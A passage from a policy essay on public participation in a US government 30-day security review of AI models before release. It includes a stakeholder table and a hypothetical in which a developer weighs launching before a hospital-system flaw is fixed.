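The Administrative Conference of the United States accepts that many narrow rules don't justify the effort. It recommends extra work for rules that are complex, controversial or affect many different interests, and the 30-day review meets all three criteria. The advice isn't binding, but the White House could follow it with little effort by publishing a short unclassified outline and asking practical questions, such as how much warning a rural hospital needs to repair its systems. For urgent rules, the Conference's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) includes separate advice on public engagement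 when an agency claims good cause to skip the proposal.

### A stakeholder map for the 30-day review

| Group | Its stake | Who could speak for it | What it would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under review | Launch date, trade secrets and a chance to fix flaws | Their own staff | Test results and reasons |
| Smaller developers and firms that build on the models | Delays, and rivals with earlier access | Trade associations and start-up coalitions | The criteria and a timetable |
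| Trusted partners | Time to repair their systems | Their own staff | Technical details of the flaws |
| Hospitals, banks and utilities that aren't partners | Attacks they had no time to prepare for | State and national associations | How officials choose partners, and unclassified warnings |
| Ordinary users | A later but perhaps safer product | Consumer groups or a citizens' panel | How long reviews take and what they change |
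| People exposed to misuse | The most to lose if testers miss a flaw or nobody fixes it | A public advocate with clearance | Which dangers testers look for, and how many remain at release |
| Workers | A short delay to new tools or automation | Unions | Whether the review considers jobs at all |
| People abroad | The same attacks, perhaps with less warning | Their governments and safety institutes | Whether foreign operators can be partners |
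| Future people | Lasting harm that a review might prevent | An official guardian, like the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales | Permanent records of tests and near misses |

Better representation would not help some of these groups much unless the review changed. The classified test measures cyber abilities, so it does not address workers' concerns about jobs and may do little for people worried about biological weapons.

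Officials could involve more experts without changing the order. They may share test results with researchers as well as developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

Suppose a developer called Titan submits a model. On day 20, government testers discover that it can break into a records system that many hospitals use. The company that makes the system needs until day 41 to fix it. Titan plans to release the model to its trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 35, just ahead of a rival.

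Titan can argue for its launch date in person. A large hospital group on the partner list gets five days with the model to protect itself, while a small rural hospital gets no notice before the launch. The small hospital's patients have the most to lose, but they don't know there is a decision to contest. Waiting six more days would be a minor inconvenience for each user.

An advocate with clearance could ask for those six days on the patients' behalf. Titan could refuse, because the review is voluntary and the order doesn't provide for an extension. But if officials had to report each year how many models went on sale before somebody had fixed a known flaw, patients' groups and legislators would at least learn that this had happened.
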